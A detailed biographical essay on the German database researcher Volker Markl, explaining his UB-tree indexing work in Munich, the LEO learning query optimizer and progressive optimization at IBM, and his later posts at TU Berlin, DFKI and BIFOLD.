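# Volker Markl: a professional biography, from TU Munich and IBM Almaden to TU Berlin and BIFOLD

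## Posts, offices and honours

Volker Markl (born 1971) is a German computer scientist who works on database systems, the software that stores and queries large collections of data. He holds the chair of Database Systems and Information Management (DIMA) at the Technische Universität Berlin (TU Berlin). He and the machine-learning researcher Klaus-Robert Müller direct the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), an AI institute at TU Berlin. Earlier, he earned his doctorate in Munich, then worked for about seven years at IBM's Almaden laboratory in California. With colleagues, he developed the UB-tree, a way of searching a table on several columns at once, and worked on LEO, an IBM prototype that learned from errors in its own estimates. In Berlin, he headed the research project that led to Apache Flink, open-source software that processes data as it arrives.

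### How a database answers a question

A relational database keeps its data in tables. An online shop might have one table with a row for each of its million customers and another with a row for each of its ten million orders. A request for data, such as every order that customers in Munich placed last week, is called a query. The user specifies what the answer should contain, and the software has to work out how to find it.

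Reading all ten million orders each time would be slow. An index is a data structure that lets a database find the matching rows without reading the whole table. The standard kind, the B-tree, keeps rows in order of one key, such as the order date, and arranges the keys in a branching tree. If every node has a hundred branches, four steps down the tree are enough to find one row among 100 million. Because it orders rows by only one key, a B-tree on the date finds last week's orders quickly but doesn't help find the expensive ones. The UB-tree was developed in response to this limitation.

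A database can usually answer a query in more than one way. To find last week's orders from customers in Munich, it could start with the customers in Munich and look up each one's orders, or start with last week's orders and look up where each buyer lives. Each sequence of steps is called an execution plan. Both plans return the same rows, but one may take far longer. The query optimizer is the part of the database that estimates how much work each plan would take and chooses the one that takes the least.

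The cost depends largely on how many rows each step produces, which database researchers call the step's cardinality. To estimate it, the optimizer needs the selectivity of each condition, the fraction of rows that satisfy it. Suppose 2 percent of the customers, or 20,000 people, live in Munich. At ten orders each, the database would have to inspect 200,000 orders. If 0.5 percent of all orders date from last week, the other plan inspects only 50,000 and looks better. Now suppose last week was the week before Christmas and the true figure is 5 percent, or 500,000 orders. An optimizer still using statistics from the autumn will pick the wrong plan.

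In an October 2022 interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), Markl described traditional query optimization as static because the optimizer examines how the data are distributed at compile time, before the query runs. Much of his work at IBM dealt with how a database can respond when the optimizer's estimates are wrong.

### From Munich to Berlin

*Prof. Dr. Volker Markl*, a profile from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), gives the fullest list of his dated posts. The list begins in 1997, when Markl became a research group leader at FORWISS, the Bavarian Research Center for Knowledge-Based Systems in Munich. He received his doctorate from TU Munich in 1999 under Rudolf Bayer, co-inventor of the B-tree. His doctoral work was on multidimensional indexing, according to *Prof. Volker Markl*, a profile from FONDA, a research project at Humboldt University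 in Berlin.

In 2001 he moved to San Jose as a project leader at the IBM Almaden Research Center, and in 2008 he returned to Germany as full professor at TU Berlin. He has held his later posts alongside the professorship.

| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | Research group leader | FORWISS, Munich |
| 1999 | Doctorate | TU Munich |
| 2001–2008 | Project leader | IBM Almaden Research Center, San Jose |
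| since 2008 | Full professor and chair of DIMA | TU Berlin |
| 2012–2018 | Status-only professor | University of Toronto |
| from 2014 | Head of Intelligent Analytics for Massive Data (present status unclear) | DFKI, Berlin |
| 2014–2020 | Director | Berlin Big Data Center |
| from 2018 | Chief Scientist (present status unclear) | DFKI |
| 2018–2020 | Co-director | Berlin Center for Machine Learning |
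| 2018–2021 | President | VLDB Endowment |
| since 2020 | Co-director, with Klaus-Robert Müller | BIFOLD |

Some of these posts involved overlapping work. The Berlin Big Data Center and the Berlin Center for Machine Learning merged to form BIFOLD, so the directorships are one continuing responsibility under changing names. The DFKI department worked closely with Markl's university group. DFKI's *Intelligent Analytics for Massive Data* describes its field as everything from acquiring data to visualising results, and lists Flink among its successes, although the software grew out of a university-led project.

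Markl clearly holds both the chair and the BIFOLD post. In April, BIFOLD (2026) appointed Begüm Demir, Konrad Rieck and Alexander Meyer as deputy directors to support its co-directors, Markl and Müller. It also called both men co-directors in a November report on a visit by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

### The DFKI post in 2026

DFKI is a non-profit public-private partnership founded in 1988. It supports 29 research areas, according to *How AI orients to the real world*, the August 2026 issue of its magazine. Markl's current role there is harder to establish than anything else in his career.

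The record is consistent until the end of 2025. DFKI listed Markl on its management board in May 2024 and still introduced him as both Chief Scientist and head of Intelligent Analytics for Massive Data in November 2025. BIFOLD's *Volker Markl elected to Leopoldina* (2026), a press release of 12 March, also describes him as head of the department.

By July 2026 DFKI had changed the opening of Markl's profile to introduce him as "Researcher" in a different unit, Cognitive Assistants. Antonio Krüger heads that unit and is also one of the two managing directors listed in DFKI's *Managing Directors & Management Board*. Further down, the same profile still lists Markl as head of his old department "since 2014" and Chief Scientist "since 2018". The November 2026 version of BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Volker Markl* similarly lists "Chief Scientist and Head" among the titles at the top, but "Associated Professor"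 at DFKI in the text below.

DFKI does not appear to have announced a change, but the conflicting lines are not equally reliable. DFKI's list of posts and prizes looks several years old. Its most recent award dates from 2021, and it omits the ACM fellowship and both academies that have since elected him. Somebody rewrote the first lines between November 2025 and July 2026 but left the rest unchanged. BIFOLD's running text is also at least partly new, because it mentions an academy election of March 2026. It uses the title "Associated Professor", which suggests an affiliation more than the running of a department.

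Markl most likely gave up the headship between November 2025 and July 2026 and kept a tie to DFKI. This inference rests on the wording of two web profiles, which an internal reorganisation or a carelessly used template could also explain.

### The VLDB Endowment

Markl's main office outside Berlin was the presidency of the VLDB Endowment (short for "very large data base"), a non-profit organisation under United States law. Its sole purpose, according to Soto's *Prof. Volker Markl Elected President of the VLDB Endowment* (2017), is to promote and exchange scholarly work in databases and related fields. Researchers know it mainly for the annual VLDB conference, one of the most important in the subject.

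Markl joined the VLDB Endowment's board of trustees in 2010 (Dießel, *Volker Markl elected to the Board of Trustees of the VLDB Endowment*, 2010). The board has 21 trustees and acts as legal guardian of the Endowment's charter. Trustees serve unpaid six-year terms, and a third of the seats change hands every two years (VLDB Endowment, *Board of Trustees*). Markl was also the Endowment's secretary for a time, and in 2017 it elected him president for four years from January 2018, with Divesh Srivastava of AT&T Labs as vice-president.

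Markl's four-year term as president of the VLDB Endowment began in January 2018 and ended in December 2021, the date DFKI gives. The Endowment lists Srivastava as president from 2022 to 2025, which rules out another account that Markl served a six-year term ending in 2024. That error may come from confusing the president's four-year term with a trustee's six-year term. Markl is now a former trustee. In September 2026, he and eight co-authors, including Srivastava and the database pioneer Michael Stonebraker, published a paper on what researchers can learn from the 1975 VLDB conference.

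### A fellowship and two academies

Markl became a fellow of the ACM in the class of 2020 for "contributions to query optimization, scalable data processing, and data programmability", as quoted by TU Berlin. Data programmability roughly means making it easier to write programs that analyse data. The citation covers work from his IBM and Berlin years but not indexing, the subject of his doctorate. The ACM is the largest international association of computer scientists, with about 100,000 members. It awards fellowships for outstanding work in computing or service to the field, and a selection committee reviews candidates nominated by their peers.

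The ACM awarded 95 fellowships for that year, three of them in Germany, according to BIFOLD (2021). The recipients made up about one in a thousand ACM members.

Later in 2021 the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities elected Markl a full member in its class for technical sciences (BBAW, *Volker Markl*). He was one of seven researchers, including his BIFOLD colleague Frank Noé, whom the academy named on 26 November (BIFOLD, 2021). The academy chooses members for outstanding scientific achievement. A 1992 treaty between the states of Berlin and Brandenburg established it in its present form, reviving the tradition of the Prussian Academy. Its tasks include advising politicians and supporting cooperation between universities and other research institutes (DFKI, *Prof. Volker Markl admitted to the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities*).

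The Leopoldina, which elected Markl in 2026, has higher public standing. Founded in 1652, it has been Germany's national academy of sciences since 2008 and has around 1,700 members from nearly all disciplines. It elects researchers whose work is internationally recognised and has had a lasting effect on their field. Membership is for life, and members are expected to help the academy advise policymakers and the public. Markl belongs to its Information Sciences section. BIFOLD quoted him as saying he was glad of the chance to bring his expertise to interdisciplinary debates.

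The profiles are less reliable on lesser prizes. DFKI credits *Pump up the Volume*, a paper on processing data with graphics chips, with best-paper awards from two conferences in 2020, SIGMOD and EDBT, whereas BIFOLD lists only the SIGMOD award. IBM's Best Mentor Award is dated 2005 in one profile and 2001 in the other. These discrepancies don't change the picture of Markl's career, but they are a reason to trust the awarding body's date over the employer's where both have published one. Best-paper awards also honour everyone who wrote the paper. Markl shared the 2025 ICDE award with five co-authors and was listed last.

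### Advisory work

BIFOLD describes Markl as an adviser to the German federal government and the European Union on big data and AI, but doesn't name the committees. Other sources record some of the appointments. In 2015 he sat on the expert commission for the Zentrum Digitalisierung Bayern, a Bavarian centre for digital technology. From 2018 he co-led the working group on technological enablers and data science at Plattform Lernende Systeme, a national forum on AI funded by the federal research ministry. According to the platform's *WG 1*, the group deals with the technical foundations of learning systems and contributes ideas to all the other working groups. Markl was also a founding member of the Big Data Value Association, a European body for research and industry.

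HIIG's *Volker Markl, Prof. Dr* lists him as a member of the scientific advisory council of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, and Software AG's *Professor Volker Markl* lists him as a member of that company's scientific advisory board. He has also advised younger firms. From 2010 to 2016 he advised Parstream, a Cologne company that Cisco bought.

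## The Munich doctorate and the UB-tree

In Munich, Markl worked on queries that restrict several columns at once, such as a request for the turnover of one product group in one quarter and one region. The usual tool was a compound B-tree, which combines several columns into a single key. If the key runs product, date, region, all the rows for one product lie together in order of date. That order barely helps a query on date and region alone, just as a phone book sorted by surname and then first name is little use for finding everybody called Anna.

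Compound keys also do badly when the first condition covers a range of values. In *MISTRAL Processing Relational Queries Using the Multidimensional Access Method UB-Tree*, Bayer and Markl (1999) compared how many pages, the fixed-size blocks that make up a table, a database would read ideally and with a compound B-tree. If a table has P pages and two range conditions keep fractions s₁ and s₂ of its rows (their selectivities), the database would ideally read only s₁ × s₂ × P pages. With a compound B-tree it reads s₁ × P, because only the first column narrows the search. In a table of a million pages, if each condition keeps 10 percent of the rows, the database reads 100,000 pages instead of 10,000.

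A separate index on each column doesn't solve the problem. The database can use the indexes to identify the rows that satisfy both conditions, but those rows are scattered across the table. *Improving OLAP Performance by Multidimensional Hierarchical Clustering* (Markl, Ramsak and Bayer, 2000) gives a small example with ten rows to a page. One condition matches 32 percent of the rows, the other 34 percent, and both together 10 percent. To fetch that 10 percent, the database has to read 80 percent of the pages.

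The remedy is clustering, which stores rows on the same page when queries tend to need them together. A B-tree can cluster rows by one key, while the UB-tree clusters them by several columns at once.

### Bayer's proposal and Markl's share

Rudolf Bayer, Markl's doctoral supervisor, proposed the UB-tree in a single-author technical report in 1996. Markl's 1999 thesis, *MISTRAL*, added a formal model of tables divided along several columns and algorithms for querying them. One algorithm finds a point's nearest neighbours, and another, called Tetris, reads a table in sorted order. Markl also developed a cost model and solved some of the problems of running UB-trees on top of existing databases.

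Accounts of who invented the UB-tree vary. In an online discussion about range queries, Markl (2001) wrote of himself and Bayer, "We invented the UB-Tree". According to the citation for Bayer's 2001 SIGMOD Innovations Award, Bayer "developed" the index with Markl (VLDB, 2001). The citation's wording fits the publications better, because Bayer proposed the index and Markl did much of the work that made it usable.

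The ordering underlying the UB-tree predates the Munich work. Hermann Tropf and Helmut Herzog used it for range searches in balanced trees in 1981 and showed how to calculate where a search should resume after leaving the requested range. Jack Orenstein and Tim Merrett, whose 1984 paper Markl cited, also built data structures on it. The Munich group developed the idea into a full access method for relational databases and then got it into a commercial product.

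The thesis shares the name MISTRAL with the larger project around it. The name stands for "Multidimensional Indexes for Storage and for the Relational Algebra", according to FORWISS's *MISTRAL*. The project's partners included SAP, Hitachi, NEC, Microsoft Research, the market-research company GfK and TransAction Software, the maker of the TransBase database.

### Searching a box

If a table has two columns, x and y, each holding whole numbers from 0 to 7, every row belongs to one of 64 cells in a grid. The UB-tree gives each cell a single number, its address, by interleaving the binary digits of the two values. For y = 5 (101) and x = 3 (011), alternating digits starting with y gives 100111, or 39.

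| | x=0 | x=1 | x=2 | x=3 | x=4 | x=5 | x=6 | x=7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y=0** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 21 |
| **y=1** | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 18 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| **y=2** | 8 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 |
| **y=3** | 10 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 26 | 27 | 30 | 31 |
| **y=4** | 32 | 33 | 36 | 37 | 48 | 49 | 52 | 53 |
| **y=5** | 34 | 35 | 38 | 39 | 50 | 51 | 54 | 55 |
| **y=6** | 40 | 41 | 44 | 45 | 56 | 57 | 60 | 61 |
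| **y=7** | 42 | 43 | 46 | 47 | 58 | 59 | 62 | 63 |

A line through the addresses in order traces a Z, then a larger Z made of smaller ones, so the ordering is called the Z-curve. Cells that are close together in the grid mostly have nearby addresses. The UB-tree stores the rows in an ordinary B-tree with the address as the key, so each page holds one unbroken run of addresses. Suppose there are five pages, covering addresses 0–3, 4–20, 21–35, 36–47 and 48–63. The runs differ in length because the split points depend on the data, and a crowded part of the grid fills more pages than an empty one.

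A query that restricts both columns asks for a box in the grid. The database finds its rows in four steps:

1. Calculate the address of the box's lowest corner.
2. Read the page that covers this address and keep the rows that lie inside the box.
3. Calculate the next address inside the box that lies beyond the end of that page.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no such address remains.

For the box where x is 2–3 and y is 4–5, the search starts at address 36. The box's four cells have addresses 36 to 39, all on the page that covers addresses 36–47, so the database reads one page and stops.

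Moving the box up one row in the table, to x 2–3, y 3–4, gives the addresses 14, 15, 36 and 37. The search reads the page 4–20, calculates that the next address in the box is 36, and jumps there. It skips the page 21–35, which a plain scan from 14 to 37 would have read unnecessarily.

The box x 3–4, y 3–4 also has four cells, but it is the bad case because it sits across the middle of the grid, where the curve makes its longest jumps. The cells' addresses are 15, 26, 37 and 48, each on a different page, so the search must read four of the five pages.

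This waste matters less for large boxes, because pages wholly inside a box contain only wanted rows, and a box's interior grows faster than its edge. Bayer and Markl's cost estimate for a multidimensional index is therefore the ideal s₁ × s₂ × P with both selectivities rounded up. Like the B-tree, the index also guarantees that the work of finding, inserting or deleting a single row grows only with the logarithm of the table's size.

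### Reading in sorted order

Many queries ask for sorted results, or for totals by group, which a database often computes by sorting first. An ordinary sort must read all its input before it can return the first row. If the input doesn't fit in memory, the database must also write intermediate results to disk and read them back.

The Tetris algorithm, which Markl, Martin Zirkel and Bayer presented at a conference in Sydney in 1999, avoids most of this by choosing the order in which it reads the pages. Suppose a query wants the whole 8×8 table sorted by y. Pages 0–3, 4–20 and 21–35 all contain cells with y = 0, so the database reads those three first. Both remaining pages start at y = 4, so the database already holds every row with y from 0 to 3. It can sort and deliver those rows, then free the memory. Only the rows at addresses 32 to 35 must wait for the last two pages.

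If the query also restricts some columns, the algorithm reads only the pages that overlap the requested box, so it filters and sorts in one pass. According to Bayer and Markl, its reading time is proportional to the size of the result, and its temporary storage grows more slowly. It also returns the first rows early, which is useful when a user is waiting for them.

### Hierarchies in a data warehouse

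A data warehouse is a database that a company keeps for analysis, separate from the systems that record its daily business. Analysts usually query it by category, such as all customers in Asia or all fruit juices. The categories form hierarchies, such as regions containing nations and years containing months. In their report, Markl and colleagues used the example of a real drinks supplier, which they called "Juice & More" to keep it anonymous. Its main table took up 7 gigabytes and had 26 million rows, each described by four dimensions: customer, product, distribution and time.

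A compound B-tree would need one fixed order for all the levels of these hierarchies. The customer and product hierarchies have four levels each, and distribution and time have two each, twelve in all. Even if each hierarchy keeps its own levels in their natural order, there are 12! / (4! × 4! × 2! × 2!) = 207,900 ways to merge them. Any order the designer picks will suit some queries but work poorly for many others.

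The team instead gave the members of each level short numbers and combined the numbers along the hierarchy. Three binary digits are enough to number eight regions. North America is number 4, or 100 in binary, so every North American customer's number begins with 100. These customers therefore occupy one continuous range, and the UB-tree can answer a question about categories by searching a box.

The encoding also makes the bad case from the grid less common. The box x 2–3, y 4–5 was quick to search because its edges coincided with the places where the curve completes one of its smaller Zs. When numbers are built from a hierarchy, the edges of a category tend to fall in such places, so the boxes that analysts ask for are often quick to search. On the juice data, the team measured speed-ups of up to ten times over conventional techniques.

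### The test inside TransBase

Markl's thesis tested the UB-tree with a prototype that ran on top of an existing database, such as Oracle or IBM's DB2, and fetched rows through SQL, the standard query language. This made the prototype easy to try on many systems but slowed it down. The next step was to build the index into TransBase itself. Existing applications could then use it without extensive changes to their queries, which was one of the stated aims of *Mistral-MDA*, a related FORWISS project funded by the Bavarian science ministry.

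Ramsak, Markl, Fenk and colleagues presented *Integrating the UB-Tree into a Database System Kernel* at the VLDB conference in Cairo in 2000. In experiments on a real data warehouse, the built-in UB-tree was faster than both the external prototype and competing kinds of index.

Real data are better evidence than data invented for a test. But besides reading the main table, a complete report looks up product and customer names and adds up the results, and the index doesn't speed up those steps. If reading the main table takes 80 percent of a report's time, making that part ten times faster makes the whole report only about 3.6 times faster. The vendor was also a co-author and had a product to sell.

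Markl had claimed gains of several orders of magnitude in his thesis, but the best result on the juice company's data in the team's March 2000 report was a tenfold gain.

Ramsak (2002), in *Towards a general-purpose, multidimensional index*, added a comparison with the R*-tree, a well-known multidimensional index that groups nearby rows into rectangles that may overlap. On geographic, census and market-research data, Ramsak found that the UB-tree answered queries faster, took less work to keep up to date and used less space. This comparison also came from inside the group, since Bayer supervised the thesis and Ramsak thanked Markl for contributing many of its ideas.

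### Two prizes

DFKI lists two honours for this work. The first is an "Outstanding Computer Science Dissertation" award from the German Informatics Society (GI) in 2000. GI gives one dissertation prize each year, and under the rules in its *Dissertation Award* (2000), each university could nominate one thesis. A yearly volume presents all the nominees. In Schweitzer Online's *Ausgezeichnete Informatikdissertationen 1999* (2000), the publisher describes every nominee as a prize-winner of their own university.

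Markl's summary of his thesis appeared in that volume. The volume's title uses the German word *ausgezeichnet*, which can mean either "outstanding" or "awarded a prize", and DFKI's entry reads like a translation of the title. TU Munich evidently nominated the thesis, but it is unclear whether Markl also won the national prize.

The second honour, the European IST Prize of 2001, went to TransBase HyperCube, the version of TransBase with the UB-tree built in, so Markl shares the credit with the rest of the team and the vendor. A jury set up by Euro-CASE, a European council of engineering academies, judged entries on technical excellence, innovation, market potential and the capacity to create jobs. According to CORDIS's *Winners of IST prizes named* (2001), the 20 winners received 5,000 euros each, and three of them would later receive a grand prize of 200,000 euros. DFKI's list mentions only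 the ordinary prize.

### How far the index spread

TransBase HyperCube was the first commercial relational database with a UB-tree, and there is little sign that a larger vendor followed. Schulz (2001) read about the method in the German computer magazine *c't* and suggested it to the developers of the open-source database PostgreSQL, noting that none of the major commercial databases offered it and that HyperCube was the only product he knew of that did. *UB-Tree*, another message to a PostgreSQL list, reports an unsuccessful search for a free implementation.

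Ramsak gave three reasons why vendors had been slow to adopt multidimensional indexes of any kind. No design had become standard for them, the way the B-tree had for single keys. Adding a new index to the core of a database was complex and expensive. And query optimizers were poor at estimating costs for multidimensional data, so a database might have such an index and still not use it well.

The UB-tree was a good answer to the second problem because it reuses the B-tree that every vendor already has. It did less to solve the third, for which Ramsak had to propose new statistics. Patents may also have been an obstacle, at least for free software, since Bayer and Markl's slides mention patent applications for both the UB-tree and Tetris.

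In one index of papers at major database conferences, 12 later papers by other authors cite *Integrating the UB-Tree into a Database System Kernel*. They include a 2003 paper on partitioned B-trees and *Learning Multi-dimensional Indexes* (2020), which uses machine learning to fit an index's layout to the data and the expected queries.

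## IBM Almaden and the learning query optimizer

At IBM's Almaden laboratory, Markl moved from indexes to query optimizers, the software that decides whether a database uses an index. Ramsak had named optimizers' poor estimates as one reason multidimensional indexes spread slowly. With colleagues in California and Canada, Markl worked on ways for a database to check its optimizer's estimates against what happened when a query ran.

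### Why estimates go wrong

An optimizer usually estimates cardinality by multiplying the number of rows in a table by the selectivity of each condition. For a table of 10 million orders and two conditions with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.02, the estimate is 20,000 rows.

The optimizer's statistics on busy tables are often out of date, because updating them after every change would take too much processing. If the database has no details about a column's values, the optimizer assumes that they are all equally common. It also multiplies selectivities as if the conditions were independent, which they often aren't in real data.

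In *CORDS* (2004), Ilyas, Markl and colleagues describe a table of ten cars, one of them a Honda Accord. The true selectivity of "make is Honda and model is Accord" is 1/10. The table contains seven makes and eight models, so the simple estimate is 1/7 × 1/8 = 1/56. This is too low by a factor of 5.6, mainly because every Accord is a Honda, so once the model is specified, the condition on the make excludes no further cars.

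For joins, which match rows of one table with rows of another, the optimizer also assumes that every row has a match. The usual estimate of a join's selectivity is 1 divided by the number of distinct values in whichever join column has more of them. Joining ten million orders to one million customers gives 10 million × 1 million × 1/1 million, or 10 million rows, one for each order. This estimate is correct if every order has a matching customer, but too high if the shop has moved half its old customers to an archive.

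Errors in cardinality estimates matter more than errors in the cost formulas. Stillger, Lohman and colleagues write in *LEO* (2001) that cost estimates for a given cardinality are off by at most 10 or 15 percent, while cardinality estimates can be off by orders of magnitude. They based these figures on their experience with optimizers, not on an experiment.

### How LEO corrected its estimates

LEO, short for "LEarning Optimizer", was a prototype built into IBM's database DB2. Michael Stillger, Guy Lohman, Markl and Mokhtar Kandil presented it at the 2001 VLDB conference in Rome. Researchers had already used actual row counts from finished queries to correct statistics in 1994 and 1999, but only for conditions on a single table. The LEO team wanted to correct errors at any step of a query plan, including joins.

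The LEO prototype had four parts. The first saved a skeleton of the optimizer's plan, with the estimated cardinality of each step. DB2 didn't otherwise keep the plan with the executable program generated from it. The second part counted the rows each step processed while the query ran.

The third part, a separate low-priority program that could run on another computer, compared the counts with the estimates. In the paper's example, the optimizer estimated that 1,149 of a table's 7,200 rows had a price of at least 100, a selectivity of 16 percent. The counters recorded 2,283 rows out of about 7,600, or 30 percent. If an estimate differed from the actual figure by more than 5 percent, the program stored a correction factor. The fourth part, inside the optimizer, looked up these factors before planning later queries and applied them to the estimates.

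LEO could apply corrections from one query to later, different queries. It interpolated between known values, so a correction learned from prices above 150 could also improve the estimate for prices above 100. This was important in data warehouses, where users seldom run exactly the same query twice.

An estimate might already include an earlier correction, so LEO calculated each new factor by this rule:

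new factor = actual selectivity × old factor / old estimate

Suppose the database's statistics give a selectivity of 0.25 and LEO has stored a factor of 2. The optimizer then estimates 0.5. If the actual selectivity is 0.6, the new factor is 0.6 × 2 / 0.5 = 2.4, and the next estimate is 0.25 × 2.4 = 0.6, which matches the actual value. Storing only 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 would have produced an estimate of 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.3, worse than the original 0.5. LEO therefore had to save the factor it used with each plan, since the stored factor might have changed by the time the query finished.

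The optimizer stored its corrections in separate tables and never overwrote the original statistics. An administrator could switch learning off if a correction led to a bad plan, or edit the correction factors by hand. Keeping the original statistics also gave every new factor the same starting point.

IBM's patent on the method, *Learning from empirical results in query optimization*, states that "under no circumstances should LEO make things worse". If the factors kept changing, the same query might get a different plan each time. The inventors suggested an initial learning phase, after which the database would freeze its plans. They noted that critical applications often need predictable performance more than the best possible speed.

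### What the tests measured

Counting rows added less than 5 percent to the running time on a 10-gigabyte version of TPC-H, a standard benchmark of business queries. The published measurements cover two of the benchmark's queries, each run on a single-processor and a multiprocessor machine.

To measure the benefit, Stillger and colleagues changed the data after the database had collected its statistics. One table grew from 7,200 rows to 21,623 and another from 2,100 to 17,949, with a different mix of prices and months in the new rows. Using the old statistics, the optimizer chose a nested-loop join, which looks up the matches for each row separately and works well when there are few rows. After LEO had learned from two simpler queries, the optimizer switched to a hash join, which handles rows in bulk. The new plan was more than ten times faster on the same data.

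Across two such changing databases, one artificial and one based on TPC-H, the best plan ran 14 times faster than its uncorrected counterpart. The conditions were favourable because the uncorrected plans relied on badly outdated statistics. Collecting fresh statistics would probably have produced some of the same gain. The team left tests on a realistic set of user queries for later.

The prototype also implemented only part of the general method. The paper's abstract lists grouping among the operations LEO could correct, but the team hadn't yet implemented that correction. The prototype used correlations only between join columns, so it would not have fixed the estimate for the Honda Accord. It couldn't change the plan of a running query, and it didn't replace plans that DB2 had stored for reuse.

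Some row counts were also unreliable. A merge join reads two sorted inputs side by side and stops when either runs out, leaving the remaining rows of the other input uncounted. LEO could use the count only if an earlier step, such as a sort, had already read the whole input.

### The trouble with learning only part of the picture

Correcting some estimates and not others can lead an optimizer to choose a bad plan. Suppose LEO has corrected its estimate for one plan to 100,000 rows, while its uncorrected estimate for an alternative is 5,000 rows and the true number is a million. The optimizer chooses the alternative because its estimate is lower. Ilyas and colleagues warned that this was likely while a feedback system was still learning, either at the start or after a sudden change in the queries.

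Their tool, CORDS, searches a sample of the data for correlated pairs of columns, so it doesn't depend on queries to reveal them. The database can then count the distinct combinations in each pair. The ten cars have nine combinations of make and model, so the estimate for the Honda Accord changes from 1/56 to 1/9, close to the true 1/10. On a synthetic database, CORDS found every correlation the team had planted, with no false positives, by sampling 4,000 rows per table.

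Partial statistics can also lead to inconsistent estimates. To estimate what fraction of rows satisfy conditions on columns a, b and c (the selectivity), an optimizer might combine a joint figure for a and b with one for c, or a figure for a with a joint one for b and c. *Collecting and Maintaining Just-in-Time Statistics* (2007), which Markl wrote with El-Helw, Ilyas and others, includes an example in which the first method gives 40 percent of the true selectivity and the second 70 percent.

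The abstract of a talk on LEO at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics proposes maximizing entropy as the remedy. The optimizer looks for a distribution of the data that agrees with all the measured figures and is otherwise as even as possible. It then bases all its estimates on that one distribution.

### Changing the plan of a running query

LEO could learn from a badly planned query only after it had finished. In their 2004 SIGMOD paper, *Robust Query Processing Through Progressive Optimization*, Markl and colleagues presented progressive optimization, which lets the database change a query's execution plan while the query is running.

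Raman, Markl and colleagues describe a mechanism for replanning a query while it runs in *Progressive Optimization in Action* (2004). Before the query starts, the optimizer calculates a validity range for each step of the plan, meaning the row counts for which the plan can still be the best one. It also inserts checkpoints that compare the actual row counts with these ranges. If a count falls outside its range, the database stops the query and plans it again.

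The online shop from the introduction shows why the range is useful. The optimizer chose a plan that it expected to inspect 50,000 orders over one that would inspect 200,000. If the plans are compared only by the number of orders they inspect, the chosen plan remains better up to 200,000. The query can therefore continue at a count of 150,000, even though that is three times the estimate. With the 500,000 orders of the week before Christmas, a checkpoint would trigger a new plan once the count passed 200,000.

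The LEO paper had already named two difficulties with stopping a query to re-plan it in a commercial product. The database has to switch plans at a point where the answer will still be correct, before it has sent any rows to the user. It also has to predict whether making and running a new plan will take less time than finishing the old one, which is awkward because that prediction depends on more estimates.

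Progressive optimization helps most with long queries, where re-planning partway through can still save time. LEO's corrections could also help short queries that run often.

### What reached IBM's products

IBM put query feedback into DB2 8.2 in a different form from LEO's. *Automated Statistics Collection in DB2 UDB* (2004), by Aboulnaga, Haas, Markl, Lohman, Kandil and others, describes the new component. Like LEO, it compared estimated with actual row counts, but it used the differences to decide which statistics DB2 should collect instead of multiplying the estimates by correction factors. This improved the estimates without major changes to the optimizer. The team listed using feedback to alter the statistics directly as future work.

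The component also monitored changes to the data. Once at least 10 percent of a table's rows had changed, it sampled the table to check whether the distribution of values had shifted enough to justify new statistics. This prepared the database for new queries, while the feedback showed which statistics current users needed most.

In a test with 11 queries on a database of car accidents, new statistics on individual columns made most queries faster but one much slower. That query had conditions on correlated columns, such as make and model. After the feedback analysis found the correlations and DB2 collected joint statistics, the query ran orders of magnitude faster. Monitoring and the rest of the component added 1 to 2 percent to query times. The database had the same four main tables as the synthetic one used to test CORDS, so the test is weak evidence of the gains customers could expect.

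IBM again described the component as part of DB2 in *Automated statistics collection in action* (2005), but customers didn't necessarily use the feedback half. According to IBM's manuals, the setting that builds statistics profiles was off by default in DB2 10.1, and in version 10.5 the feature was unavailable for databases that were split into partitions or used several processors for one query. Many large data warehouses work in one of these ways, so the feature was missing from many of the systems where complex queries are common.

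| Work | Published | Documented form |
|---|---|---|
| LEO's correction factors | 2001 | Prototype in DB2 |
| CORDS | 2004 | Prototype on top of DB2 8.1 |
| Progressive optimization | 2004 | Research prototype of DB2 |
| Automated statistics collection | 2004 | Part of DB2 8.2 |
| Just-in-time statistics | 2007 | Prototype in DB2 |
| Feedback-based statistics for Informix | 2007 | Prototype |

The just-in-time system used LEO's output to decide which statistics to collect while planning a query. *Integrating Query-Feedback Based Statistics into Informix Dynamic Server* (Behm, Markl and colleagues, 2007) describes a prototype that built single-column statistics from query feedback for Informix, another IBM database. The prototype took a fresh sample of the data if the estimates drifted too far from the actual figures.

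IBM also patented progressive optimization and the feedback-driven collection of statistics. The first patent, granted to Lohman, Pirahesh and colleagues (2008), lists Markl as an inventor under the misspelt name "Marki Volker". The second went to Markl, Aboulnaga and colleagues (2010), two years after Markl moved to Berlin. Neither patent shows that IBM sold the invention. According to the ACM, Markl had received eighteen patents by October 2022.

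### From correction factors to neural networks

Researchers still cite LEO. It ranks 98th in one list of database papers that counts only citations within four major conferences and weights each by the importance of the citing paper. The 2004 paper on the component that reached customers ranks 4,659th. By this measure, the prototype has influenced research far more than the product feature.

IBM now uses neural networks for the problem LEO addressed. Its *Db2 Machine Learning Optimizer Technology Preview*, for version 11.5, notes that the ordinary optimizer still assumes conditions are independent when it lacks joint statistics. According to IBM's *Experience the Power and Simplicity of the AI Query Optimizer* (2026), Db2 12.1 introduced a learned cardinality model for single tables, and version 12.1.3 added one for joins. These models estimate cardinality directly, whereas LEO corrected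 estimates from a conventional formula.

IBM (2025) found that some queries ran 100 times faster with the new optimizer. The overall improvement on the 99 queries of TPC-DS, another standard benchmark, was 17 percent. This difference is a good reason not to treat LEO's fourteenfold gain as typical.

One link between the two efforts is Calisto Zuzarte, who worked with Markl on just-in-time statistics and later wrote about the new system for Db2 users. Zuzarte's *The AI Query Optimizer in Db2* presents AI as the next stage for optimizers, after fixed rules and then cost estimates.

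Markl returned to learned optimizers in June 2022 with a commentary, *Making Learned Query Optimization Practical*. He began with the number of possible plans for a query. A database can join tables in different orders and carry out each join by several methods, including merge, nested-loop and hash joins. For ten tables joined one after another, there are 10! orders and 3⁹ ways to assign those three methods to the nine joins. That makes about 71 billion plans, not counting the choice of indexes.

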